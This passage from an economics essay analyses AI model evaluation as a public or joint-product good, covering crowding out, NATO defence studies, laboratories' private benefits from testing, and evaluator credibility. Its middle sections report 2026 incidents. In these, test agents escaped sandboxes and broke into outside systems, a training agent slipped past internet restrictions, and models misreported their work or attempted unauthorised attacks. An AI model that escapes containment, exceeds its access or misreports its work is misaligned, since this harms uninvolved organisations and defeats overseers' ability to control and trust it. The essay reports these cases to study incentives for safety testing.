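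B would also be tempted to cheat. If it stopped paying, it would save $14m and lose only about $4.8m worth of evaluation that year. If the deal then collapsed, B would lose $3.3m a year compared with staying in, so it would take nearly three years for the loss to outweigh the gain. That's a long time in frontier AI, where a task suite can wear out in 14 months. The other laboratories would also have to notice that B had stopped paying, which could be difficult if much of the spending was internal. The calculation also leaves out competition, which may make a laboratory unwilling to pay for something that helps a rival.

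Social pressure might instead lead laboratories to give more. Faias and colleagues describe a model by the economist Robert Sugden in which people feel obliged to match what others give, provided the others are giving what they should. If everyone agrees on what each should give, they provide an efficient amount of the public good. Laboratories that value evaluation as differently as A and C do may struggle to agree on that.

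Cooperation wouldn't necessarily prevent crowding out. Faias and colleagues report that total contributions rise if contributors expect their own payments to encourage others to pay more, but that the neutrality theorem can still hold. A better reason to doubt full crowding out is that government and laboratory money doesn't always buy the same thing. A government can pay for a simulated network, but the developer still has to pay its own staff to prepare an unreleased model for testing on it.

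## What changes if evaluation is a joint product

In the running example, laboratory A cared only about the total amount of evaluation everybody paid for, so it was willing to let others pay. Companies usually also benefit privately from testing their own models, if only because they can fix a fault before a customer finds it. When the example includes these private benefits, all three laboratories pay, and most of a government grant adds to their spending instead of replacing it. Total spending is still far below what would be best for everyone, and the shortfall is largest for tests that don't benefit the company paying for them.

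### The Cornes–Sandler model

The standard model of a joint product comes from Cornes and Sandler's *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods* (1984). They preferred the term "easy riding" to "free riding" because most contributors to a public good pay something, though less than they should, whereas a free rider pays nothing.

In their model, each unit of an activity costs *p*. It gives the buyer *a* units of a private characteristic, which nobody else enjoys, and gives everyone *b* units of a public one. For a company testing its own AI model, the private characteristic might be early knowledge of the model's faults, and the public one might be published evidence about what such models can do.

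Let v be what another unit of the private characteristic is worth to the buyer, and w what another unit of the public one is worth to the same buyer. Taking everyone else's purchases as given, the buyer stops when

p = a × v + b × w

The group as a whole does best when

p = a × v + b × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

which is Samuelson's condition with a private term added. The buyer already counts all of the private benefit, so the only thing missing from its calculation is what the public characteristic is worth to other people. If a is zero, the private term disappears and the activity is a pure public good again.

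### The three laboratories with private benefits

To keep the arithmetic simple, let a, b and p all equal 1. The laboratories still value total evaluation Q at 40 ln Q, 25 ln Q and 15 ln Q, and the outside public values it at 120 ln Q. Each laboratory now also gets a private benefit from its own spending q, worth 30 ln q to A, 20 ln q to B and 10 ln q to C. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones.

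Laboratory A stops spending when

30/q + 40/Q = 1

which rearranges to q = 30 ÷ (1 − 40/Q). The same steps give 20 ÷ (1 − 25/Q) for B and 10 ÷ (1 − 15/Q) for C. The three amounts have to add up to Q. If Q were 80, the laboratories would want to spend 60, 29.1 and 12.3, which comes to 101.4 and is too much. If Q were 100, they would want to spend only 88.4. The sums agree when Q is about 92.3, with A paying 52.9, B 27.4 and C 11.9.

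If the laboratories decided together, each would count the benefit to all three, so 80/Q would replace 40/Q, 25/Q and 15/Q. Their total spending would be 60 ÷ (1 − 80/Q), which equals Q when Q is 140. If they also counted the benefit to the outside public, 200 would replace 80 and Q would be 260.

| $m a year | Pure public good | Joint product |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories acting separately | 40 | 92.3 |
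| Best total for the three laboratories | 80 | 140 |
| Best total for everyone | 200 | 260 |
| Acting separately, after a state grant of 30 | 40 | 113.5 |
| Separate total as a share of the best for everyone | 20% | 36% |

The last row is a version of Cornes and Sandler's index of easy riding, which divides the amount people actually buy by the amount that would be best. Their index covers only the contributors, and for the three laboratories alone it rises from 50% to 66%.

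The gap between the best total and the actual one grows only slightly, from $160m when evaluation was a pure public good to about $168m, because private benefits raise both totals. But the shortfall matters less. Another dollar from A is now worth about $2.73 to everyone combined, down from $5, and the net gain that the group misses by acting separately falls from about $162m a year to $102m.

The example makes it look more certain than it is that every laboratory will pay something, because with a logarithm the first dollar of a laboratory's own testing is worth an unlimited amount to it. If the private benefits were instead 30 ln(1 + q), 20 ln(1 + q) and 10 ln(1 + q), C's first dollar would bring it only about $10 of private benefit, but C would still pay around $11m, and the total would be near $90m. A laboratory pays nothing only if its first dollar is worth less than a dollar to it.

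The best total spending for everyone depends on where the private benefits come from. If a good test result lets A sell a safer product, society gains. If B's customers merely switch to A because of the result, A gains only what B loses, and the best total falls back to $200m. The laboratories could then spend too much. If the private benefits were three times as large and came entirely at competitors' expense, the laboratories would spend about $211m between them, $11m more than the best total for everyone.

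### How much private money a grant displaces

Suppose again that the state spends $30m a year on shared evaluation work that gives no laboratory a private benefit. Total spending, Q, is now the laboratories' spending plus this $30m, and it comes to about $113.5m. A cuts its spending by $6.6m, B by $1.8m and C by $0.4m. Together they withdraw $8.8m, so crowding out is about 29%, compared with 100% when evaluation was a pure public good.

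A doesn't cut its spending by the whole $30m because it would lose too much of its private benefit. If its own spending fell to $22.9m, another dollar would bring it $1.31 in private benefit alone.

Ribar and Wilhelm (2002), in *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior*, derive a general formula for this. Let s be the amount by which one contributor cuts its payment when somebody else pays another dollar. Add up s ÷ (1 − s) over all the contributors and call the sum S. The share of the next grant dollar that crowding out cancels is then

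S ÷ (1 + S)

Before the grant, s is about 0.30 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.02 for C. S is therefore about 0.57, and the first dollar of the grant displaces 36 cents of laboratory spending. The last dollar of the $30m displaces 23 cents, because by then the laboratories are spending mostly for private reasons. The average over the whole grant is the 29% given above. In the pure version, s is 1 for A, so S is infinite and crowding out is complete.

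Adding contributors affects crowding out in two opposing ways. Each new contributor cancels a bit more of the grant, which increases crowding out. But Ribar and Wilhelm show that more contributors also means more of the public good, so each one cares less about adding to it and pays mainly for the private benefit, which reduces crowding out. For many of the utility functions that economists commonly use, the second effect is larger and crowding out shrinks towards zero. This happens in the running example, where the first grant dollar would displace only about 5 cents if there were ten copies of each laboratory.

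There are only a few frontier laboratories, so partial crowding out is more plausible than no crowding out. Evidence from charities with thousands of donors is therefore a poor guide to what the laboratories would do.

### Giving for a warm glow

Economists who study charity use equations of the same form for a different reason. A donor to famine relief gets no product in return, but may enjoy having given. Andreoni (1989) called this a "warm glow" in *Giving with Impure Altruism*. Andreoni (1990) added social pressure, guilt and sympathy as possible motives in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*. Such donors don't regard a government's gift as equivalent to their own, so government giving only partly crowds out private giving. Andreoni also concluded that moving money from less altruistic people to more altruistic ones would raise total giving, which can't happen among contributors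 in the pure model.

Ribar and Wilhelm chose their data partly to separate warm glow from material benefits. People who give to a local hospital or church may expect to use it themselves, but Americans who give to relief work abroad almost certainly won't use it. Ribar and Wilhelm followed private donations and government funding from the United States to 125 international relief and development organisations from 1986 to 1992. After controlling for changes in need, changes of chief executive and fixed differences between organisations, they found little evidence that donors gave less when the government gave more, or when similar charities spent more.

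Laboratory experiments, which usually involve small groups of donors, had found considerable crowding out. Historical studies had also found it in the 1930s, when private welfare giving in the United States declined as public relief expanded. Ribar and Wilhelm argue that the experiments and the studies of large charities could both be right, since their theory predicts partial crowding out in a small group and often almost none in a large one.

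Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) point out in *Why Do People Give?* that good public policy and fundraising both depend on how much giving comes from altruism and how much from warm glow. For evaluation, it also matters whether a private benefit comes from paying for a test or from having one's model tested.

A company can learn about its model's faults from a test whoever pays for it, whereas a donor gets a warm glow only from his own gift. Suppose the state spends its $30m on testing A's models and gives A the results. A gets the private benefit of $30m of testing for free, so it cuts its own spending from $52.9m to $22.9m. The total stays at $92.3m, and crowding out is 100% again, although evaluation is still a joint product.

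Whether a grant adds any evaluation therefore depends on what it buys. In the example, a shared testbed that no laboratory would have built for itself adds about 71 cents of evaluation for every dollar of the grant. Free testing for one company adds nothing until its value exceeds what the company was already paying for testing. A philanthropist who funds testing out of warm glow, the satisfaction of having helped, behaves differently from either laboratory because someone else's grant can't replace that satisfaction.

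### Which tests the laboratories buy

Private benefits also affect the mix of tests. Suppose there are two kinds, and the laboratories and the public value total spending on each as they do in the running example. The first kind also brings the private benefits of 30, 20 and 10 times ln q. The second brings none, perhaps because it concerns a danger that no customer asks about. The benefits of the two kinds add up, so a laboratory's spending on one doesn't affect how much it wants to spend on the other.

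The first kind is then the joint product in the table, and the second is the pure public good. Laboratories acting separately spend 92.3 on the first kind, about 36% of the 260 that would be best for everyone. They spend 40 on the second, 20% of the best amount of 200. About 70% of their spending goes to tests with a private benefit, compared with 57% if they spent the best amount on each kind.

The bias grows with the private benefit. If the private benefits from the first kind of test were three times as large, and were real gains to society, the laboratories would reach about 56% of the best total for those tests but still only 20% for the others.

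A grant from a charity or government for the second kind of test would add nothing to total spending until it exceeded the $40m that A already pays, because A would cut its own spending by the amount of the grant. This is true even though another dollar spent on those tests would be worth $5 to everyone. A small funder would do better to look for tests that no laboratory pays for, since a grant there would displace no private money.

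Cornes and Sandler assume that a and b are fixed, so nobody can buy more of the private characteristic without also producing more of the public one. A laboratory can often change these proportions. The last dollar that A spends gives it about 57 cents of private benefit and 43 cents as its own share of the public benefit. Suppose A could redesign the test to yield 50% more of the private characteristic and 50% less of the public one, for instance by concentrating on faults peculiar to its own product. The dollar would then be worth $1.07 to A, so A would make the change, but the dollar's total value to everyone would fall from $2.73 to $1.93.

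### When one laboratory's spending encourages another's

In the running example, each laboratory spends less when the others spend more, although A cuts its spending by only about 30 cents for each extra dollar the others spend, and C by 2 cents. Cornes and Sandler found that a contributor may instead spend more when others do, if the private and public characteristics are complements.

To test this, they hold the amount of the private characteristic fixed, add some of the public one, and take away enough money to leave the person no better off than before. The two characteristics are complements if he will then pay more for another unit of the private one, and substitutes if he will pay less.

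Complementarity has to be strong enough to outweigh the usual reason for cutting back, which is that more of the public characteristic makes the next unit less valuable. Leaving aside changes in how well off the contributor is, its spending rises if

a × (rise in v) > b × (fall in w)

when others supply one more unit. In the running example, another $1m from B or C lowers what A's next dollar adds to its public benefit by about half a cent. If it raised the private value of A's next dollar by more than half a cent, A would spend more.

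This could happen if a test score is useful mainly for comparison. A's score on a simulated network may mean little to a buyer if no other model has been tested on it. Once B and C have paid to have their models tested on the same network, buyers may start asking A for its score. The opposite could happen if B finds and publishes a weakness that all similar models share, because A would then have less to learn from its own testing.

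When contributors respond positively to each other's spending, an initial increase can grow. Suppose two laboratories each spend 60 cents more for every extra dollar the other spends. If the first adds $1m for a reason unrelated to the second's spending, the second adds $0.6m, the first adds another $0.36m, and so on until total spending has risen by $2.5m. Cornes and Sandler show that with two contributors this process settles down only if the product of the two responses is less than 1, and in this example it is 0.36.

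*The Comparative Static Properties of the Impure Public Good Model* (Cornes and Sandler, 1994) confirms that others' contributions can raise one's own even without income effects, which is impossible in the pure public good model.

Joint products also weaken the old idea that easy riding must get worse as a group grows. Suppose a fourth laboratory, identical to C, enters the market. With a pure public good, it pays nothing and the total stays at 40, which falls from 20% to 18.6% of the total that would be best for everyone. With a joint product, the total rises to about 100, and the share falls only from 35.5% to 35.1%. If the characteristics were strong complements, the share could rise.

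Unequal payments also don't prove that laboratories value evaluation differently. In the 1984 paper, two contributors with identical tastes and incomes can end up paying very different amounts if each would cut its own payment by more than a dollar when the other paid a dollar more. The one that initially expects little from the other pays most of the cost.

### Tests on NATO's defence budgets

Economists have tested the joint-product model most thoroughly on military alliances, where the pure public good model also had its early success. Olson and Zeckhauser treated NATO's defence as a pure public good, but later economists also considered the purposes of the weapons.

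A nuclear deterrent is close to a pure public good for an alliance, because it deters an attack on ten countries as well as on nine, provided the enemy believes its owner would use it. Conventional forces are further from a pure public good, because troops have to spread out when the alliance has a longer border to defend, and a country can bring its own soldiers home when it wants them for something else. Much of the benefit of an army therefore stays with the country that pays for it.

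Cornes and Sandler describe how this led James Murdoch and Todd Sandler to predict that NATO members would respond differently to their allies' spending once the alliance changed its doctrine. In the 1960s NATO relied mainly on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces were weaker than those of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, so Murdoch and Sandler expected members to cut their budgets when their allies spent more. Under the later doctrine of flexible response, NATO planned to meet an attack with conventional forces first and escalate in steps. European members now needed their own armies, and nuclear and conventional weapons became complements. Murdoch and Sandler therefore expected a member's response to its allies' spending to become less negative or even positive after 1973, the year to which Cornes and Sandler date the change. They tested this on nine members and found strong support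 for it.

Sandler and Murdoch (1990), in *Nash-Cournot or Lindahl Behavior?*, then compared the pure and joint-product versions directly, using the budgets of ten NATO members from 1956 to 1987. They estimated what each country would spend if it took its allies' budgets as given, which is how the laboratories behave in the running example. They also estimated what each would spend under a cooperative Lindahl arrangement, in which members pay according to what defence is worth to them and the total is efficient.

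When countries took their allies' budgets as given, the joint-product version did better than the pure public-good version for all ten. The data were less clear on whether countries decided separately or cooperated, supporting separate decisions for five and Lindahl's cooperative arrangement for none.

The result for all ten countries is impressive, but the joint-product model owes some of its advantage to having an extra term. The pure model is a special case of it, and adding a term can't make a model fit the same data worse. Statistical tests can allow for that, but it is harder to allow for Sandler having helped develop the theory and co-written both studies that tested it.

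Other researchers have disagreed about whether NATO members cooperate or decide separately. *Burden sharing in NATO* (2003), which itself models the alliance as a cooperative game, cites 1991 work by Gonzalez and Mehay that found more support for cooperation. That dispute is about whether members bargain, so it doesn't show that defence is a pure public good.

NATO may also be an imperfect guide to the AI industry because its members wanted one another to be strong, at least against the Soviet Union, whereas laboratories compete for customers. The NATO studies are good evidence that a private return can change how a contributor responds to others' contributions, but they don't show how large the effect would be for a laboratory.

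### Whether the model can fail a test

Critics can fairly object that private benefits can be used to explain any level of spending. An economist can point to a private reason when a small country spends heavily on defence, as Portugal did in 1964, and conclude that another small country had no such reason when it spends little. When the only evidence for a private benefit is the spending it is supposed to explain, no pattern of spending could count against the model.

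In the running example, some set of private benefits will fit any pattern of spending in which every laboratory pays something and the total is more than $40m. Suppose A and B each spend $10m and C spends $60m, although C gains the least from the total. Private benefits of 5 ln q for A, about 6.9 ln q for B and 48.8 ln q for C reproduce those figures.

But once an economist has chosen the private benefits, the model predicts how the laboratories will respond to a grant. With the benefits just described, a state grant of $30m for shared work should make the three laboratories cut their spending by about $5.9m, or 20% of the grant. The exact figure depends on the use of logarithms, since a different curve could fit the same starting point and give a different response. But a cut of the full $30m would contradict this model, and would be hard to reconcile with any private benefit that A could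 get only from its own spending.

Comparing two kinds of grant would be a stricter test because it depends less on the shape of the curve. If a laboratory's private benefit comes from having its own model tested, free testing for that laboratory should displace more of its money than an equal grant for a shared testbed. If the benefit comes from being seen to pay, as with warm glow, the two grants should displace similar amounts. If evaluation is a pure public good and both grants buy equally useful public evidence, both should displace private money dollar for dollar.

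Researchers could also check the prediction about the mix of tests, as long as they ranked the tests by private benefit before looking at the budgets. To rank them, they could ask customers which results they read, or see which tests appear in sales contracts. If the prediction is right, tests near the top should get closer to the best level of funding than tests near the bottom that are equally important to the public. Judging which tests are equally important would be hard.

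The NATO studies also suggest looking for a change with a known date. If insurers began to require a certain kind of test report, for example, the private benefit of those tests would rise, and spending on them should rise relative to spending on tests the insurers didn't require. An increase in both would prove little, since more capable models could also cause it.

Whether a laboratory spends more or less when its competitors spend more is weaker evidence. An increase would count against the simplest pure public good model, but it could come from a sense of fairness as well as from complementary benefits. A partial cut is also ambiguous, because income effects can produce one even when evaluation is a pure public good. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs a measure, independent of the laboratory's evaluation budget, of what it gains from testing its own models.

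## What laboratories gain and lose by evaluating their models

The running example used invented numbers for the private benefits. Real benefits come from several sources, and some stay with the company that pays for a test while others go mostly to its competitors. The example also left out some downsides of testing. A test can reveal a reason not to sell the model, and a badly contained test can damage someone else's computers.

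### Finding faults early

A company that finds a fault before release pays for the repair and perhaps for a delay, but if a customer finds it first, the company may also lose that customer.

In September 2026, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to finish long tasks with little human help. Its researchers found that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Both faults could have cost money for a business that gave the model access to its systems.

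Most of what a company learns by evaluating its models is about its own product, so it keeps most of the benefit. Competitors also learn something if the company discusses the results. For example, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said publicly that there was a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and stopping it from giving up too easily. Anyone training a similar model can use this information for free.

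### Scores that help to sell a model

Companies also use good scores as advertising, as they did with SWE-bench Verified when they announced new models.

Alarming results may work as advertising too. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that finding a model could help with a cyberattack also implies that it is very good with computers. Developers can draw attention to such findings by choosing which outsiders get access and which results to feature in the system card, the document they publish with a new model. Leicht doesn't document a case of this, and the argument is hard to check because an honest warning and a boast can look the same.

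He also thinks that publicity favours tests of what a model can do over tests of what it is likely to do. A headline about a model deceiving its users is almost as good if the model does so 1% of the time as if it does so 50% of the time, so there's little reward for measuring the rate carefully.

The company with the best score keeps the advertising benefit, and much of that benefit may come from customers who would otherwise have gone to a competitor. Advertising therefore gives companies a strong reason to pay for tests, but what they gain from it is a poor measure of the tests' value to society.

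### Tests reused for training

Laboratories can also use a simulated workplace or computer network to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training process makes successful behaviour more likely. Like a test, this needs a task, somewhere to carry it out and an automatic way of marking it. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes how researchers trained a model in a detailed environment they had designed for evaluation.

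Such environments can be worth a lot to a laboratory. Barber and Denain, in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter, cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1bn on training environments over the following year. The discussions don't show that Anthropic spent that much, but they suggest that an environment could easily be worth more for training than as a test.

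Laboratories try hard to keep this benefit to themselves. Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations, lost business from laboratories after some of its staff joined Meta. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, explains that these laboratories didn't want Meta to have access to the data they most wanted.

Training a model on an environment also makes that environment unreliable as a test of the model. If a laboratory trains on its whole test suite, its product improves, but the public can no longer trust the test results. The laboratory can partly avoid this by reserving different tasks for the final test, although building two sets of tasks costs more than building one.

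### Evidence for buyers, investors and insurers

A business that builds an AI model into its own product takes on some of the model's faults. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that such a business can use public assessments to understand the liability it might inherit, and that investors can use them to judge their exposure.

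A buyer couldn't learn much from the frameworks themselves. These are company policies for managing catastrophic risks, and Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They covered only written commitments, so a company with a vague policy might still test its models well, and a buyer would need test results to find out.

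Buyers seem to influence what companies test. An academic interviewed for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) said that businesses concentrate on toxic output because their corporate risk models already include it. Insurers have a similar reason to ask for test results, since they would pay for some of the damage, but it is less clear that any of them charges less to cover a well-tested model.

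One test can serve several audiences. In February 2025, Scale AI announced that developers could have their models tested once, using methods it was developing with the US AI Safety Institute, and share the results with a network of government institutes "if desired". Scale AI was selling the service, but it could plausibly save developers from repeating tests. Developers also benefit from the option not to share, because they can publish good results and withhold bad ones. A careful buyer would treat a missing result as a warning, but only if they knew that the test had taken place.

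### Preventing an accident that hurts the whole industry

If one laboratory's model caused a disaster, governments might restrict every laboratory and customers might stop trusting the others' products. Suppose such a disaster would cost laboratories A, B and C in the running example $250m, $150m and $100m. C could run a $2m test of its own model that would make the disaster one percentage point less likely. The test would save the industry an expected $5m, but only $1m of that would go to C, so C wouldn't run it. A would gain $2.5m and would pay for the whole test, but it can't test C's model without C's permission.

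The events of 2026 give some support to the idea that one laboratory's accident can harm the others. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* lists incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and reports that political figures from both major American parties had backed limits on AI development. Such limits would presumably also apply to companies that hadn't had an accident. But President Trump dismissed the calls for stronger guardrails, so the harm to other companies was still mostly a threat. A laboratory might even gain from a competitor's accident if customers switched to it.

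Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure the risk from their models relative to their competitors' models. This could lead each company to relax its standards a little because the others had done so.

| Benefit of testing | What the company keeps | What competitors get |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults early | A better product and fewer lost customers | Lessons about faults that similar models share, if the company publishes them |
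| Scores for advertising | New customers | Usually a loss of customers |
| Environments reused for training | A more capable model | Little, unless a supplier sells them the same environment |
| Evidence for buyers | Sales, and perhaps cheaper finance or insurance | A kind of evidence that buyers may accept from them too |
| A lower risk of an industry-wide accident | Protection for its own business | Protection for everyone else's |

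In the running example, protection from a shared accident would be part of the value of total spending, Q. The other benefits mostly raise the value of a laboratory's own spending, q.

### When a test stops a sale

On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual conference for software developers, OpenAI announced that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for those developers' business. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, called the decision a delay, while the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release. Either way, because of what its own staff had found, OpenAI gave up sales of a model that it considered more capable than its predecessors.

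A company that expects to have to act on a bad result has less reason to look for one. Let p be the chance that a test finds a serious fault, L the loss the company itself would suffer if it released the model with that fault, K the profit it would lose by holding the model back, and c the cost of the test. The test pays for itself if

p × (L − K) > c

Suppose p is 0.2, L is $60m, K is $100m and c is $5m. Finding the fault would make the company $40m worse off, and the test has an expected value to the company of 0.2 × (60 − 100) − 5, or −$13m, so the company wouldn't run it. If the fault would also cost outsiders $200m, the test is worth 0.2 × (260 − 100) − 5, or $27m, to society as a whole, even if all of the company's lost profit is a loss to society.

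If the company could hide a bad result and release the model anyway, it would lose only the $5m it spent on the test. The other $8m is the expected cost of having to act on the result, which the company might have to do because staff would object or the result would get out. This pressure makes a bad result useful to the public, but it also makes the test less attractive to the company.

OpenAI did evaluate its model, and it acted on what it found. It may have expected a large loss of its own (L in the formula) from releasing a model that exceeded its authority, since several of its agents had already exceeded theirs that year. If L were $150m, the test in the example would be worth $5m to the company. We can't tell from one announced case how often companies avoid testing, because a company that doesn't run a test has no bad results to report.

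### When a test harms somebody else

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CBS News, Anthropic disclosed the same month that its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. Mint reports that the Australian government and the United Nations later discovered that OpenAI's agents had used similar but less extensive techniques to get into their websites. Many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never intended to release, so a decision not to sell the models would not have prevented those incidents.

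These outsiders hadn't agreed to take part in a test and had no say in how much the laboratory spent on containing it. Economists call such a cost an externality.

To see how it affects containment, suppose that a laboratory which spends x million dollars a year on containment can expect 1/x serious escapes a year, and that each escape does $100m of damage. If the laboratory had to pay for all of the damage, it would choose x to make

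x + 100/x

as small as possible, which gives x = 10. If it bears only $10m of the damage from each escape, it minimises x + 10/x instead and spends about $3.2m. Escapes then happen about once every three years rather than once every ten, and the expected damage rises from $10m to about $32m a year. The laboratory saves $6.8m on containment, while the world suffers nearly $22m more damage.

Some risk remains even at the best level of spending, so the breach doesn't prove that OpenAI had spent too little. But OpenAI afterwards introduced a new system for monitoring agents and required engineers to use stronger guardrails in tests. It could probably have done some of this earlier if it had given more weight to the possible damage when setting its budget.

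The changes didn't prevent another failure. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be training offline found a gap in the internet restrictions and consulted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two more hours or longer. OpenAI then paused training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. The company now bore some of the consequences of poor containment itself, which gives it a reason to spend more on containment. The pause also shows that a laboratory may have to stop testing its models if it can't do so safely.

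### What companies report about social impact

If companies choose which tests to pay for based on private benefits, they should give more attention to topics that matter to customers than to equally important topics that don't. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues provide some evidence on this, although they studied what companies report rather than what they spend.

The researchers looked at 186 reports that developers had published with new models, and at 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties. The rest came from developers, and 20 of these developers had also assessed other companies' models. The researchers scored each report from 0 (no mention) to 3 (detailed evaluation) on seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, differences in performance between groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions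 of people who prepare data or moderate content.

Developers' release reports mentioned sensitive content most often, in half of cases. Privacy appeared in 17% of the reports, and the working conditions of data workers and moderators in only 8%. The researchers also interviewed ten people, five of whom worked at for-profit companies. One of the five said that evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

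This is roughly what the joint-product model predicts. A chatbot that insults a customer embarrasses the business that bought it, whereas few customers ask how much a content moderator earns. But privacy doesn't fit the model well, since many businesses worry about leaks of personal data. Reuel and colleagues think both privacy and moderation labour lack reliable evaluation methods, so even a well-meaning developer would struggle to assess them. Interviewees also mentioned staff shortages and the time it takes to design new tests.

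Environmental reporting is a better test because developers had already shown that they could do it. Its average score was at least 2 in the middle two quarters of 2022 but only 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025, and a missing method can't explain that fall. One interviewee said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies didn't want to look bad. Politics and commercial interest are hard to separate here, since a politically awkward topic is also bad for business.

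Non-profit organisations and companies had the same average reporting score across the seven topics, 0.56, which is evidence against the profit motive as the explanation for thin reporting. On environmental costs, however, non-profits averaged 1.33 and academic developers 1.50, against 0.59 for industry. This supports the idea that companies hold back where the results might embarrass them, though the sample included only about 20 models from non-profits and universities.

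In the paper, developers' own reports averaged 0.77 for detail and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64, but this gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers collected developers' reports for every model on their list, whether or not the reports covered social impact, but found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of those topics. Developers therefore got a zero for ignoring privacy, while academics who ignored it were never in the sample. Some of the gap would appear even if both groups were equally diligent.

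The study also leaves out the tests for dangerous capabilities by AISI, METR and Apollo Research because they fall outside its seven topics. Companies may run many tests they never publish. The study modestly supports the prediction that private benefits affect which tests get done, and its best evidence is the decline in environmental reporting.

### Whether evaluators do the laboratories' work for them

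Some critics think that outside evaluation benefits the laboratories too much. In *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, argues that evaluators use charitable and public money to test companies' models for free, while the companies decide who gets access, when, and under what confidentiality terms. The evaluators then list the companies as partners on their own websites. He thinks this helps the companies' public relations and shifts the burden of proof to outsiders, who have to show that a model is dangerous when the company should have to show that it is safe.

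In the running example, free tests for laboratory A only replaced A's own spending. The critic's complaint about free testing is likewise right if evaluators supply tests that laboratories would otherwise have paid for. The complaint is weaker for tests of dangers that no customer asks about, since the laboratory might not have run them at all.

The charge about legitimacy is harder to dismiss. The essay quotes METR's chief executive as saying that none of METR's work up to then had provided "meaningful oversight", partly because confidentiality agreements left it without formal permission to raise the alarm. Leicht, who supports evaluation, is also concerned that people may get used to ignoring worrying results if evaluators keep publishing them and companies keep releasing the models. He would like each evaluation to lead to a clear recommendation about release, from the evaluators or someone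 else.

Commenters on the essay replied that evaluators had helped get AI laws passed, and that a government can enforce a law more easily if people already know how to do the tests. One of them also thought it unfair to criticise evaluators for having worked at AI companies, because financial regulators likewise hire from banks for their expertise. He took the fear of losing access to models more seriously. The essayist has an interest of his own, since he recommends ControlAI as a better use of donors' money.

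Another reply is that outside tests reveal things a company might not publish. According to Mint, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, tampering with software that other people rely on. A tendency to attack targets without permission is much harder to advertise than skill at hacking, though Leicht's point about frightening results as advertising could still apply.

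OpenAI's own testing kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, so the case doesn't contradict the ControlAI adviser's claim that no outside evaluation had ever blocked or delayed a release. Outsiders can also report only what they are able to observe. Reuel and colleagues recorded no third-party evaluations of the working conditions of data workers and moderators, because the evidence is in the companies' own contracts and payrolls.

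## How the source of money affects the credibility of results

The running example treated a dollar of testing as equally valuable to the public whoever paid for it, which is true only if outsiders believe the results equally. A hospital that suspects an evaluator of going easy on a client will probably ignore the evaluator's reassurances, however many tests it ran. A laboratory's money can therefore pay for more testing but leave the public with less usable evidence.

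### How much credibility an evaluator can afford to lose

Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous. A careful evaluator catches 18 of the 20 and raises no false alarms, so it clears 82 models, two of them dangerous. When it clears a model, a reader can lower their estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 2.4%. A lenient evaluator also raises no false alarms but catches only six dangerous models. It clears 94 models, 14 of them dangerous, so its approval lowers the reader's estimate only to about 15%.

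Readers often can't tell which kind of evaluator produced a report. If they think the two kinds are equally likely, a clean report lowers their estimate to 9.1%. An honest evaluator therefore reassures readers much less, just because they have grounds for suspicion. Its warnings remain as credible as before in this example, since neither kind of evaluator raises false alarms.

To see when laboratory money is worth taking, let D be what an evaluator gets from donors, L what laboratories offer it, and k the share of its former credibility that its findings would keep if it accepted. If the public value of its work is the amount of testing multiplied by its credibility, the offer helps when

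k × (D + L) > D

which is the same as k > D ÷ (D + L). An evaluator with $10m from donors that is considering $5m from laboratories has to keep more than 10/15, or two thirds, of its credibility. If it keeps 80%, its $15m budget does as much good as $12m of fully trusted testing. If it keeps 60%, the figure is $9m, and it should have refused.

In the 100-model example, a clean report lowered the reader's estimate by 17.6 percentage points when the evaluator was known to be careful and by 10.9 when it was under suspicion. The second drop is 62% of the first, just short of the two thirds needed.

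The rule probably favours laboratory money too much, because evaluators usually learn less from the last $5m of testing than from the first. If the value of testing rises with the square root of the budget, the evaluator has to keep 82% of its credibility. Donors may also move their money elsewhere. If they move $3m, the budget rises only to $12m and the threshold under the original rule is 83%.

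An evaluator could try to keep laboratories' money separate from its other funding. If readers discounted only the reports that laboratories had paid for, the other $10m of work would keep its full value, and the laboratory-funded reports would help as long as anybody gave them some weight. But readers would have to believe in the separation, which is harder when the same staff write both kinds of report.

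Donors aren't neutral either. People who fund an evaluator because they fear a catastrophe may give more after an alarming result, and readers who think those fears are exaggerated may discount the evaluator's warnings. However, a donor usually has less to lose from a particular finding than the company whose product is being evaluated.

### Why an assessor goes easy on its client

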